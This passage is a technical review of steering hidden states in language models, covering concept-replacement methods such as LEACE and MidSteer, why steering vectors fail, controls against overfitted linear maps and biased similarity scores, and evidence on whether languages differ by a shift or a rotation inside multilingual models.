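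LEACE needs labels only for fitting, and it does not assume that the hidden states are Gaussian. Belrose and colleagues showed that it is usually an oblique projection, so it does not simply delete the component of h along m₁. It deletes exactly that component if the hidden states have first been rescaled to be uncorrelated with unit variance, because C is then the identity.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) extends this idea from removing a concept to replacing it. Its first extension, LEACE-Switch, requires the covariance with the label to change sign. It subtracts 2r(h)m₁ instead of r(h)m₁, which swaps the two sides. This makes sense only if every example has either the concept or its opposite. The swap also always works in both directions. In an image model, it turned horses into motorcycles but also spoiled requests for motorcycles, lowering the images' match with the prompt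 from 70.7 to 53.3.

MidSteer instead has separate labels for the source and target concepts. It requires the steered states to have the covariance with the source label that the original states had with the target label. If the two concepts are equally common, and m₂ is the target concept's mean minus μ, the solution is

h' = h + r(h)(m₂ − m₁).

On average, states with the source concept move to the target concept's mean, and states with a reading of zero don't move. The concepts don't have to cover the whole dataset, but the source concept must be represented at least partly linearly at the chosen layer, because otherwise m₁ is zero and the reading is undefined. In the image model, MidSteer replaced the horses just as well and left the motorcycle score at 70.7.

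| Method | Required covariance of steered states with the source label | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Zero | Hiding the concept from linear classifiers is enough |
| LEACE-Switch | The original covariance with its sign reversed | Every example has the concept or its opposite |
| MidSteer | The original covariance with the target label | The source concept has a linear trace |

All three minimise the average squared change. None uses paired examples, so MidSteer can map the average horse to the average motorcycle but cannot determine which motorcycle should replace a given horse.

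In language models, Gaintseva and colleagues tested replacing one concrete concept with another, such as dog with cat, and, as a safety test, replacing toxicity with helpfulness. They estimated the overall covariance from 50,000 examples and the concept covariances from 1,000, and steered the output of every attention layer. For the safety test, Llama 2-7B-Chat continued prompts that already contained toxic text. Automatic classifiers scored toxicity and helpfulness, and another language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the outputs preserved four unrelated concepts, including sarcasm and mathematics. The table gives the results at strength 5, meaning that the push is multiplied by 5.

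| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer lowered toxicity by about a quarter without hurting the unrelated concepts. At strength 3, ordinary steering did little damage but barely reduced toxicity (0.369, against 0.309 for MidSteer). Helpfulness did not rise under any method, so MidSteer suppressed the source concept without visibly adding the target. MidSteer's mathematical guarantee holds only at strength 1.

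More importantly, the comparison doesn't show whether a matrix works better than adding a constant vector. Its "ordinary steering" subtracts a multiple of the hidden state's component along the steering vector. The amount subtracted depends on the hidden state, so this is already a matrix method. The experiment does support using covariance to choose the matrix.

### When one vector fails

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* provides the clearest evidence on where constant vectors fail. Joschka Braun fitted difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of contrasting answers for each, and tested them on 500 other questions. The vectors worked on average, but on about a third of the questions they made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

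Vectors worked better when the differences within the individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and this agreement was the best predictor of success. The steering vector is the average of all the differences. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, because the differences largely cancelled out.

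More data would probably not have helped, since about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most cases. Rewriting the training prompts in seven formats also made little difference to how well the vectors steered, although the vectors pointed in quite different directions. Braun concludes that a constant offset is too restrictive for many behaviours.

When the differences between paired source and target states vary, a matrix can do better than a vector only if the hidden state predicts which difference is needed. For example, a matrix could learn the pattern if the required push varies with the topic of the question, but not if it varies for reasons that aren't linearly encoded in the hidden state. Regressing the differences on the source states and testing the fit on new pairs would separate these cases. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering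 Vectors in Language Models*, say they are unsure whether their findings carry over to matrix methods.

Covariance matching may not help with behaviours that are hard to steer. In the examples that Braun plots, the two groups have similar shapes along the steering direction, even for these behaviours, so Gaussian transport would have little to correct along that direction. A dataset can have disagreement between pairs without a difference between covariances.

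Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, confirmed the link between agreement and success on six newer models and 38 datasets, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.82. A signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared distance between the means by the total variance within the groups, did slightly better overall. But they suggest instead that steering fails because the estimated vector is wrong, in which case a better vector might be enough. In artificial data with a known true direction, both measures closely tracked how near the estimated vector was to that direction. Their evidence from real models is correlational and limited to multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

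Steering also depends on the choice of layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering works best where the concept can be decoded by applying the model's output step directly to a middle layer. How well the concept could be decoded this way correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of steering across five models. At some layers, the concept was present but not aligned with the output, and adding the vector had no effect.

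### Cleaner vectors and smaller matrices

Covariance can help to repair a poor steering vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) look for directions along which the states for the target concept vary a lot and those for other concepts vary little. They project the difference in means onto these directions and add the result as a steering vector. Covariance thus determines which vector they add, but they add the same vector whatever the input state.

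They tested the idea by deliberately drawing about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. The unprojected vector then pointed mostly towards the topic (a cosine of 0.85), and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector was nearly perpendicular to the topic direction and scored 0.543. Their method beat all six rival steering methods on all four benchmarks with all three models, although a plain instruction in the prompt did better on AxBench, a benchmark of varied concepts. The rivals did not include the full covariance-matching map of Singh and colleagues.

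Linear-AcT, the coordinate-by-coordinate map of Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, has a diagonal matrix, so comparing it with the difference in means compares a limited kind of matrix with a shift. For personality traits, Linear-AcT beat the difference in means on Llama 3.1 (82.9 against 75.2) and Qwen3 (81.6 against 77.2) and roughly tied on Gemma 2. For emotions, it was worse on all three models, by 9 to 27 points. Extra flexibility evidently does not guarantee better steering, though Linear-AcT also acts on several layers, while the vector acts on one.

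LinEAS, introduced in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), also uses a diagonal matrix and trains all layers' maps together. Training adjusts the slopes and offsets to bring the sorted values of each coordinate in the steered group closer to those in the target group. With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, this cut the toxicity of a small Gemma 2 model by a factor of 5.5. A diagonal matrix needs few examples because it has few entries, but it cannot mix coordinates. In the four-point example, scaling the coordinates by 0.5 and 2 would match the sorted values exactly, but the points would again land on the wrong partners.

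Full matrices have done much better than vectors on some tasks. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) steered the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J to carry out simple word tasks without instructions. They computed their matrix by ridge regression of the target states on themselves, so it preserves the directions where those states are large and shrinks the others. The matrix reached 52.8% accuracy on antonyms, compared with 31.2% for the best added vector, and 85.3% on naming capitals, compared with 63.9%. On capitalising words, where the vector already reached 95%, the matrix added less than two points. These are the best results over all layers and settings, and the matrix had one more setting to tune. Because the matrix is computed without any source states, its success is not evidence that one group's geometry maps onto another's.

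## How can a real correspondence be told from a flexible fit?

When there are fewer pairs than coordinates, a matrix can map almost any set of hidden states exactly onto any other, even if every English sentence is paired with the wrong French translation. A small error on the pairs used to fit the map is therefore no evidence that the two sets share structure.

### Why a matrix can fit shuffled pairs

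Suppose we have 500 pairs of hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, as Wang and colleagues did. To predict one target coordinate, least squares has 4,096 weights to choose and only 500 equations to satisfy, one per pair. If the source states are in general position, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the equations always have a solution. The same is true for every other target coordinate. The minimum-norm solution for the whole matrix is

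W = X'(XX')⁻¹Y,

and multiplying it by X gives XW = XX'(XX')⁻¹Y = Y, an exact fit. Nothing in this calculation depends on what Y contains, so the error is still zero after we shuffle the rows of Y. Ridge regression leaves some error, but with a small penalty very little, for true and shuffled pairs alike.

Even a map restricted to rotations can closely fit unrelated vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths, and a rotation can map any 500 perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other 500 of that length. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so a rotation would fit shuffled pairs of them less closely, but its training error is still hard to interpret.

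Maps fitted to true and shuffled pairs make different predictions for new items. For a new source state x, the map returns xX'(XX')⁻¹Y, a weighted sum of the 500 target states, with weights that depend only on the source states. If the two sets share the same structure, the weights that approximately rebuild x from the source states also approximately rebuild its partner from the target states. After shuffling, the same weights multiply the wrong target states.

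The four-point example illustrates this. An affine map in two dimensions can fit any three pairs exactly, so we fit the first three and hold out the source point (3, 0). Because (3, 0) = (5, 1) + (1, 1) − (3, 2), any affine map sends it to the same combination of the three targets. With the true partners, the map correctly predicts (5, 6) + (5, 2) − (4, 4) = (6, 4). If we instead pair (5, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 2) with (4, 4), (5, 6) and (5, 2), it predicts (4, 8), a squared distance of 20 from the right answer. Both fits have zero training error. But a single held-out point may not reveal a wrong pairing, because swapping only the partners of (5, 1) and (1, 1) still gives the correct prediction.

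### Controls, from weakest to strongest

Testing on held-out pairs rules out memorisation of the training pairs, but what else it rules out depends on how the two sets differ. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a factuality direction that stayed accurate even under their "opposite day" prompt. Throughout a conversation about whether the model was conscious, it still classified general science questions correctly, but it reversed on questions about consciousness. If a steering map is meant to work in long conversations, some of the held-out pairs should come from long conversations.

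The next control is to shuffle the training pairs, refit the map, and test it on correctly matched held-out pairs. The refitted map can still give a lower error than leaving the states unchanged, because it moves them towards the target mean, which does not depend on the pairing. The difference in held-out error between this map and the one fitted to the true pairs measures how much the pairing contributes.

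The shuffled runs must repeat every choice made in the real one, including the choice of layer, since the best of many layers will score well by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a general correction for similarity scores. They shuffle the pairing 200 times, set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the resulting scores exceed, and rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.5. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same correction to all its measures and picks the best layers again after each shuffle. Gröger and colleagues say that if the items form groups, such as sentences from the same article, the shuffling must take the groups into account. For translation, shuffling within a topic would also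 show whether the map matches sentences or only topics.

Comparing the fitted map with the identity map (W = I and b = 0) separates the map's improvement from similarity that was already there. This baseline is easy to beat when the two models were trained separately, because nothing in their training aligns their coordinates. It can be harder to beat within one multilingual model, where a sentence and its translation may already have similar representations.

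A map can pass all these tests and still do no more than a steering vector. To check for this, we compare it with a steering vector that adds the difference in means, ȳ − x̄, and report how much of the steering vector's held-out error the matrix removes. The usual R² does not measure this, because its baseline is a map that sends every input to the target mean. In the four-point example, a matrix that only matched that baseline would have an R² of zero but half the steering vector's error. The main comparison of maps by Zhou and colleagues includes a no-change baseline but omits the means-only shift.

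Restricting the matrix shows whether the result depends on its flexibility. A rotation still has 8.4 million free numbers, far more than the roughly 2 million in 500 target states, but success on held-out pairs would support the rotation claim as well as the affine one. A low-rank restriction reduces the flexibility much further. If W = I + D and D has rank 10, the map has about 82,000 free numbers and can change a hidden state only along ten directions. If this map predicted held-out pairs as well as the full matrix, that would show that the full matrix's other directions add nothing useful.

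All these controls concern geometry, which a model might not use. Activation patching tests whether it does by replacing a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another and measuring how the output changes. For example, Zhou and colleagues run an English model on a prompt about one country's capital, map its hidden state for the country's name, and insert the result into a German model that is reading about a different country. They then check whether the first country's capital becomes a more likely answer. As an upper limit, they insert the German model's own hidden state for the first country. As controls, they insert the unmapped English state and random numbers with the same mean and covariance as the English states. The random numbers rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the right size would have the same effect.

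### Why CKA and retrieval accuracy can disagree

Retrieval accuracy, or P@1, is the share of held-out source states whose nearest target state after mapping is the correct partner. "Nearest" can mean the smallest distance or the highest cosine similarity. With 1,000 candidates, random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of hidden states without a map. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for comparing neural networks. After centring X and Y, its linear version is

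CKA(X, Y) = ‖X'Y‖² / (‖X'X‖ ‖Y'Y‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. An equivalent way to compute it is to make a table of dot products between all the items in each set, XX' and YY', and take the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a set leaves its table unchanged, and rescaling the set multiplies every entry by the same number, so neither affects CKA.

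In the four-point example, the squared entries of X'Y add up to 68, and ‖X'X‖ and ‖Y'Y‖ are both √68, so CKA is 1 before we apply any map. The table gives both scores for the maps from the earlier sections, with the nearest target chosen by distance.

| Map | CKA | P@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25% |
| Matching the means | 1 | 0% |
| Gaussian transport | 0.47 | 0% |
| Quarter turn | 1 | 100% |

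Without a map, (5, 2) is the nearest target to all four source points, so one of them is matched correctly by luck. CKA is the same for the useless shift and the perfect rotation because it ignores both operations. It can show that some rotation might align the two sets, but not whether anyone has found it. When Zhou and colleagues rotated one model's hidden states onto another's, CKA also stayed the same, at 0.713, while retrieval accuracy rose from 0.2% to 88.7%.

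CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which the states vary most. A direction with ten times the standard deviation of another contributes 10,000 times as much to ‖X'X‖². Retrieval can depend on much smaller differences, such as whether a sentence is about a cat or a dog. A map that improves the match along high-variance directions and blurs the low-variance ones will therefore raise CKA and lower P@1.

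### Recent criticism of the similarity scores

A single unusual item can dominate CKA. Davari and colleagues (2023) took two identical sets of representations and moved one item in one copy. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), this lowered their CKA from 1 to almost zero, although a classifier could still separate the classes as well as before. The moved item's dot products become so large that the other dot products barely affect the score.

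With few items, the error goes the other way. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA tends towards 1 even for random, unrelated data as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of items. If all coordinates are independent with equal variance, the expected value for n unrelated pairs in d dimensions is roughly

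d / (n + d).

For 500 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the chance level of CKA is 0.89. It is lower for real hidden states because they vary mostly along fewer directions, but how much lower can only be measured by shuffling the pairs. Debiased CKA removes most of the problem.

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they improve. Earlier evidence for it came from comparing image and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The more capable the models were, the more alike their representations seemed. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure that calculates what share of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Gröger and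 colleagues conclude that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which items are close together, but not in the distances between items.

The nearest-neighbour evidence depends on the size of the pool from which neighbours are drawn. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the share of common neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Two models may both pick the only other car in a small pool, but with more items available, the image model can find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. Agreement remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the pool, so the models do share broad categories.

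Neither criticism settles whether models converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that scores fall in a larger pool at least partly because the scale changes, as the ten nearest neighbours are then much closer. They also find that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend in CKA. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, while the trend stayed positive in comparisons at a fixed layer.

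A similarity score for a steering map means little without its chance level and the size of the candidate pool. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026), which compares representations of astronomical objects, looks for neighbours only among 3,277 held-out objects and reports chance agreement of 0.31%. Retrieval accuracy also depends on the pool. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy fell from 88.7% to 77.5% when they added the training sentences to the candidates. This test is harder because an overfitted map tends to produce outputs near its training targets.

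### Can patching give a false positive?

Activation patching doesn't depend on a similarity score, but it can change a model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) describes how this happens. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is +1 for one kind of input and −1 for another, but later layers don't use it. The second controls the output but is dormant, meaning it is zero for every normal input.

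Patching only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the state (1, 0) into the state (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The output changes because the dormant second coordinate is now active. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output, even though this result makes the diagonal look like the direction the model uses to tell the inputs apart.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a reply by Wu and colleagues (2024), who argue that relying partly on an ignored direction is not in itself a fault, because a real feature may extend along both used and ignored directions. If normal inputs had the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the same diagonal patch would be legitimate, although later layers would still ignore half of it. In that case, patching the second coordinate alone would also work, which gives a way to tell a legitimate patch from an illegitimate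 one.

*Parasite Features* also shows that the problem can arise without a dormant direction. In its experiments, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a small Pythia model preferred a singular or a plural verb, though English has no such rule. The map had connected a direction that separates the genders to an unrelated direction that controls verbs. The paper proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also make such a connection.

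A more worrying case involved a plausible feature, the carried one in two-digit addition. A map identified two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B that controlled whether the model carried a one, but deleting them reduced its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use these dimensions for addition, but it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion. A plot of the plane they span also supports this conclusion, because normal inputs lay in a region where the patch had no effect. For a genuine feature, they would already lie in the regions that produce their outputs.

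### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection. They criticize causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers train an invertible map that turns hidden states into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, and map the result back. If the network's output then changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

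Sutter and colleagues proved that a map that can be any invertible function can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. These include that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that, for each possible output, every layer has some hidden state that produces it. The map can then perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network, by working out the whole input from the hidden state, computing whatever the algorithm requires, and writing a state that gives the desired answer.

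The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random, untrained weights.

One reply is that the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves, and their map failed when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the issue to older "triviality arguments" in philosophy, which suggested that almost any physical system could count as running almost any program. They argue that the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow is through generalisation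 and prediction.

The other reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies. In the sentence-completion task, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task. This restriction makes false positives rarer but doesn't eliminate them, as the invented gender rule shows.

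Regression fits a steering map using only pairs of hidden states, whereas the maps in these experiments were trained to produce the desired outputs. Regression therefore doesn't favour a pathway merely because it changes the output, so a successful patch is better evidence of a real correspondence. Researchers lose some of this advantage if they try many layers and strengths and keep whichever produces the output they want. To keep it, they can choose these settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

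## Do languages share linear structure inside one multilingual model?

Inside a single multilingual model, most evidence supports the simplest map between languages, which adds a constant vector to one language's hidden states to get another's. Rotations fit known word pairs almost perfectly but often fail on new ones.

### Subspaces for 88 languages

Chang and colleagues studied the smaller version of XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing tokens in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they ran web text through the model and collected about 262,000 hidden states at every layer. Below, each language's affine subspace is defined by its mean, x̄, and its directions, the columns of V.

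As mentioned earlier, XLM-R's predictions became only slightly worse when each hidden state moved to the nearest point in its own language's subspace:

h' = x̄ + (h − x̄)VV',

With another language's subspace, perplexity rose a great deal.

This could be because the languages vary along different directions, or because the other language's subspace passes through that language's mean, which may be far from the states being moved. To separate these explanations, Chang and colleagues kept the other language's directions but shifted the subspace to pass through the original language's mean. In the middle layers, perplexity was then only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace. In the deeper layers, the wrong mean had caused most of the earlier damage.

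They also compared the languages' covariances directly, ignoring the means. In layers six to eleven, the average difference between two languages was as large as the change from rotating one language's states by less than five degrees, or from stretching or squeezing them along every axis by a factor of less than 1.6. For Spanish and Chinese in layer eight, the figures were two degrees or a factor of 1.53. The angle and the factor express the same distance, but the angle makes it sound smaller than it is. If states spread 30 times as far in one direction as in another, a two-degree rotation makes the narrow spread almost 1.5 times as wide.

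When two covariances are equal, Gaussian transport reduces to a shift, so these results support the shift claim as an approximation. However, they cover only the shapes of the clouds, because Chang and colleagues did not pair sentences with their translations.

They also found directions that separate nouns, verbs and adjectives, and along these directions words clustered by part of speech regardless of language. If French were a rotated copy of English, the noun–verb direction would generally differ between the two. This evidence favours a shift over a rotation, though it comes from plots of a few directions.

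Shifting the states from one language's mean to another's also made XLM-R predict many more tokens from the second language. Combining the shift with a projection onto the second language's subspace worked better still. On average over layers and language pairs, the share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language's fell from 75% to 21%. The combined map is

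h' = ȳ + (h − x̄)VV',

where ȳ and V now belong to the target language. This is an affine map with W = VV', so here a matrix did add something to the vector. Chang and colleagues suggest that some directions carry information in one language and almost none in the other, so that variation along them acts as noise after a plain shift. The projection removes it. The test counts only which vocabulary the tokens come from and doesn't check whether they are good translations.

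XLM-R is one fairly small model, and 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European, which may make languages in general look more alike than they are. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) covers more languages and does compare translations. It uses representations of words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, taken from the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model. Its score is the average distance between different concepts divided by the average distance between words for the same concept in different languages. Subtracting each language's mean raised the score from 1.15 to 2.46 for words on their own, and from 2.25 to 2.69 for words inside a standard sentence.

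This is better evidence for the shift claim because it depends on which words mean the same thing. It also shows that the claim is only approximate, since if languages differed only by a constant vector, subtracting the means would make translations coincide and the score would be infinite.

### Rotating 4,397 concepts into English

Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, tested the rotation claim. They took 4,397 nouns from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, that had entries in English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai. They fitted Procrustes rotations from each other language into English for ten models from four families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters.

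Each rotation was fitted on 3,000 concepts and tested on the other 1,397. The "ceiling" comes from a rotation fitted on all 4,397 concepts, including the test items. The table gives retrieval accuracy (P@1) for Llama 2 13B. In the "last token" rows, the input is only the word. In the "prompted" rows, the input is a request to summarise the concept in one word of the given language.

| Language and input | No map | Rotation, unseen concepts | Ceiling |
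|---|---|---|---|
| French, last token | 30.78% | 32.00% | 98.50% |
| Basque, last token | 13.67% | 5.65% | 96.99% |
| Thai, last token | 0.86% | 0.36% | 90.19% |
| French, prompted | 59.27% | 53.61% | 87.47% |
| Basque, prompted | 20.26% | 15.75% | 75.30% |
| Thai, prompted | 1.36% | 1.93% | 46.39% |

Peng and Søgaard read the high ceilings as a sign that concepts have nearly the same geometry in every language. But the hidden states of Llama 2 13B have 5,120 coordinates, more than the number of pairs, so much of even a rotation's fit may come from its flexibility. Computing a ceiling for shuffled pairs would show how much. For Thai, a rotation fitted with the answers found 90% of them, but one fitted without them got only five of 1,397 words right, so a high ceiling can be weak evidence of shared geometry.

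By contrast, the accuracy on unseen concepts probably understates how well a rotation can work, so a poor score doesn't prove that no good rotation exists. With 3,000 pairs, at least 2,120 of the 5,120 directions remain undetermined, and Procrustes rotates those arbitrarily. For French with last-token states, accuracy rose from 15% with 1,000 training concepts to 25% with 2,000 and 32% with 3,000, so more pairs would probably have helped. With 1,000 concepts, the rotation was half as accurate as using no map.

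Rotations generalised best for French and Romanian, which are related to English. About 15% of the concepts are also spelled the same in French and English, compared with 5% in Basque and English. Results also depend on the model, not only on how closely the languages are related. In Aya 101, which was built for 101 languages, retrieval for Thai reached 38% with no map and 32% with a rotation on unseen concepts, so training can evidently bring Thai close to English.

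Prompting lowered the ceiling but raised accuracy on unseen concepts for all three languages. Peng and Søgaard conclude from the lower ceiling that prompting breaks some of the linear alignment. Prompted states may instead vary along fewer directions, which would make the rotation overfit less. The higher accuracy on unseen concepts is more relevant to steering, since a steering map has to work on text it was not fitted to.

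The study gives the rotation claim some support for French and very little for Basque or Thai in Llama 2. In four of the six rows, retrieval was worse with the rotation than with no map, which also counts against the claim. The structure that makes it possible to match French words to their English counterparts is mostly present before any rotation.

Peng and Søgaard do not report results for shifting the means, the natural alternative. Jung and colleagues come closer to that comparison because they centre the Korean and English states in every condition, so their "unaligned" version amounts to a shift with no rotation. Using only the similarity between each word and its nearest neighbour in the other language, a classifier could tell emotion words that lack a single-word translation from those that have one. It scored 0.81 from Korean to English and 0.76 from English to Korean, where 0.5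 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Jung and colleagues conclude that such models need no further alignment for this purpose. A shift was enough for this task, which is less demanding than finding the right translation.

### Concept, output language and remainder

The case that Wendler makes for a constant shift rests on treating a hidden state as a sum:

h = concept + output language + remainder.

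The output language is the language the model is about to write in, which may differ from the one it has been reading. When a model translates a German word into Italian, the state just before the answer should contain the part for Italian. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the input and output languages are the same because XLM-R fills gaps in a text using the language of that text.

If the sum is right, the difference between the Italian and Chinese states for "book" equals the difference for "lemon", apart from the remainder.

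Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for a shared concept stage in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a middle layer to see which word the model would predict there. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" (flower).

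In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. From layer 41 to 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the correct Chinese character. The Chinese character became more probable only in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar in the 7B and 13B models, and for other languages.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 works with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than translating into English first. In the middle layers, the hidden states were only about a fifth as closely aligned with the model's output vectors for words as those vectors were with one another, so most of a middle-layer state has no effect on what the logit lens displays.

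This fits the proposed sum, but it is only an observation of the states. It doesn't show whether later layers use the parts separately, or whether a shift, a rotation or another matrix relates two languages.

### Swapping the concept without the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea with activation patching on Llama 2 7B. The model translated "book" from German to Italian in one run and "lemon" from French to Chinese in another. They copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

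| Layer of the patch | What the second run tended to write |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| Later layers | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle band, the patch changed the output language but not the concept. Information about the output language had reached the last token by then, but information about the concept had not.

This result alone doesn't show that a concept has the same representation in every language. The model could have a German-specific representation of "book" and use a separate procedure for translating German into Italian. To test this, Dumas and colleagues replaced the state of the word being translated, from a chosen layer onwards, with an average of the states for "book" from five prompts, each with a different input language and a different output language.

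If each state is the sum of a shared concept part and a language part, averaging a word's states across languages keeps the concept part and blends only the language parts. If "book" instead has a separate representation in each language, the model might not be able to use the average. Llama 2 gave the concept's Chinese translation a higher probability when patched with the averaged state than when patched with a state from a single prompt. The same happened in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over different prompts while keeping the languages fixed brought no such gain. The model could also write a definition of a word from its averaged state.

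This is good causal evidence for a shared concept part, although only for simple, mostly picturable nouns. It is weaker evidence for an exact shift between languages, because the average could also work if the difference between languages varied from word to word, as long as all the states for "book" lay close together and far from those for "lemon". The experiment does not fit a rotation or any other matrix, so it does not test claims about such maps.

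In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B saved during training. They used 398 concepts and checked the whole translated word, whereas Dumas and colleagues had measured the probability of its first token. For most language pairs, translations from averaged states were at least as accurate as ordinary ones, even early in training. How well a language fitted the shared space depended on how much of the training data was in that language.

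They also read the outputs and found that some of the improvement did not come from better translation. Many words have several senses, and averaging over languages can favour the sense that is scored as correct. The French word "femme", for instance, can mean "woman" or "wife". Patching also made the model less likely to copy a word that is spelled the same in both languages, such as "coin", which means "corner" in French. Something similar may explain part of the gain that Dumas and colleagues saw. This doesn't undermine the evidence for shared concepts, since choosing between senses depends on information about the concept, but it is a reason not to treat the gain as a measure of how well languages align.

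### A direct test of the shift

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, provide the most direct test of the shift claim. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then intervened on the last token of the badly translated prompt in four ways:

- They replaced its state with the state for the same sentence in the good direction.
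- They replaced it with the state for a different sentence in the good direction.
- They replaced it with the average state for the good direction.
- They kept the state and added the difference in means between the two directions, an ordinary steering vector.

When the good direction was into English, all four interventions began to work at the same depth. The table shows how much closer the output came to the correct English translation, as measured by chrF++, which scores overlap in short sequences of letters and words.

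| Intervention | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average state | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference in means | 6.7 | 29.4 |

At layer 16, adding one constant vector had as large an effect as inserting the state for the same sentence. This strongly supports a shift. A matrix could improve little on the vector at this layer, because even a perfect map from one direction's states to the other's could only reproduce the same-sentence state.

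One layer later, at layer 17, the content of the inserted state began to affect the results. When two translation directions shared a target language, inserting the state for the same sentence improved the translation, while inserting the state for a different sentence made it worse. On a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the state for the same question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while a state for another question left it near the 25% expected from guessing. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of stages in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though at different depths.

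The result was clear for switching the output to English. The choice of a specific language other than English appeared only around layer 24, and interventions on the last token did not change the model's choice between closely related languages. So the experiment doesn't establish that one vector turns Norwegian output into Swedish.

It also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Llama 2 determines the output language, Italian, before the concept, "book". The difference in either prompts or models could explain the discrepancy. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on recalling facts in which the concept and the language appeared in the opposite order. The order may therefore depend on the task, even if both stages occur in every case.

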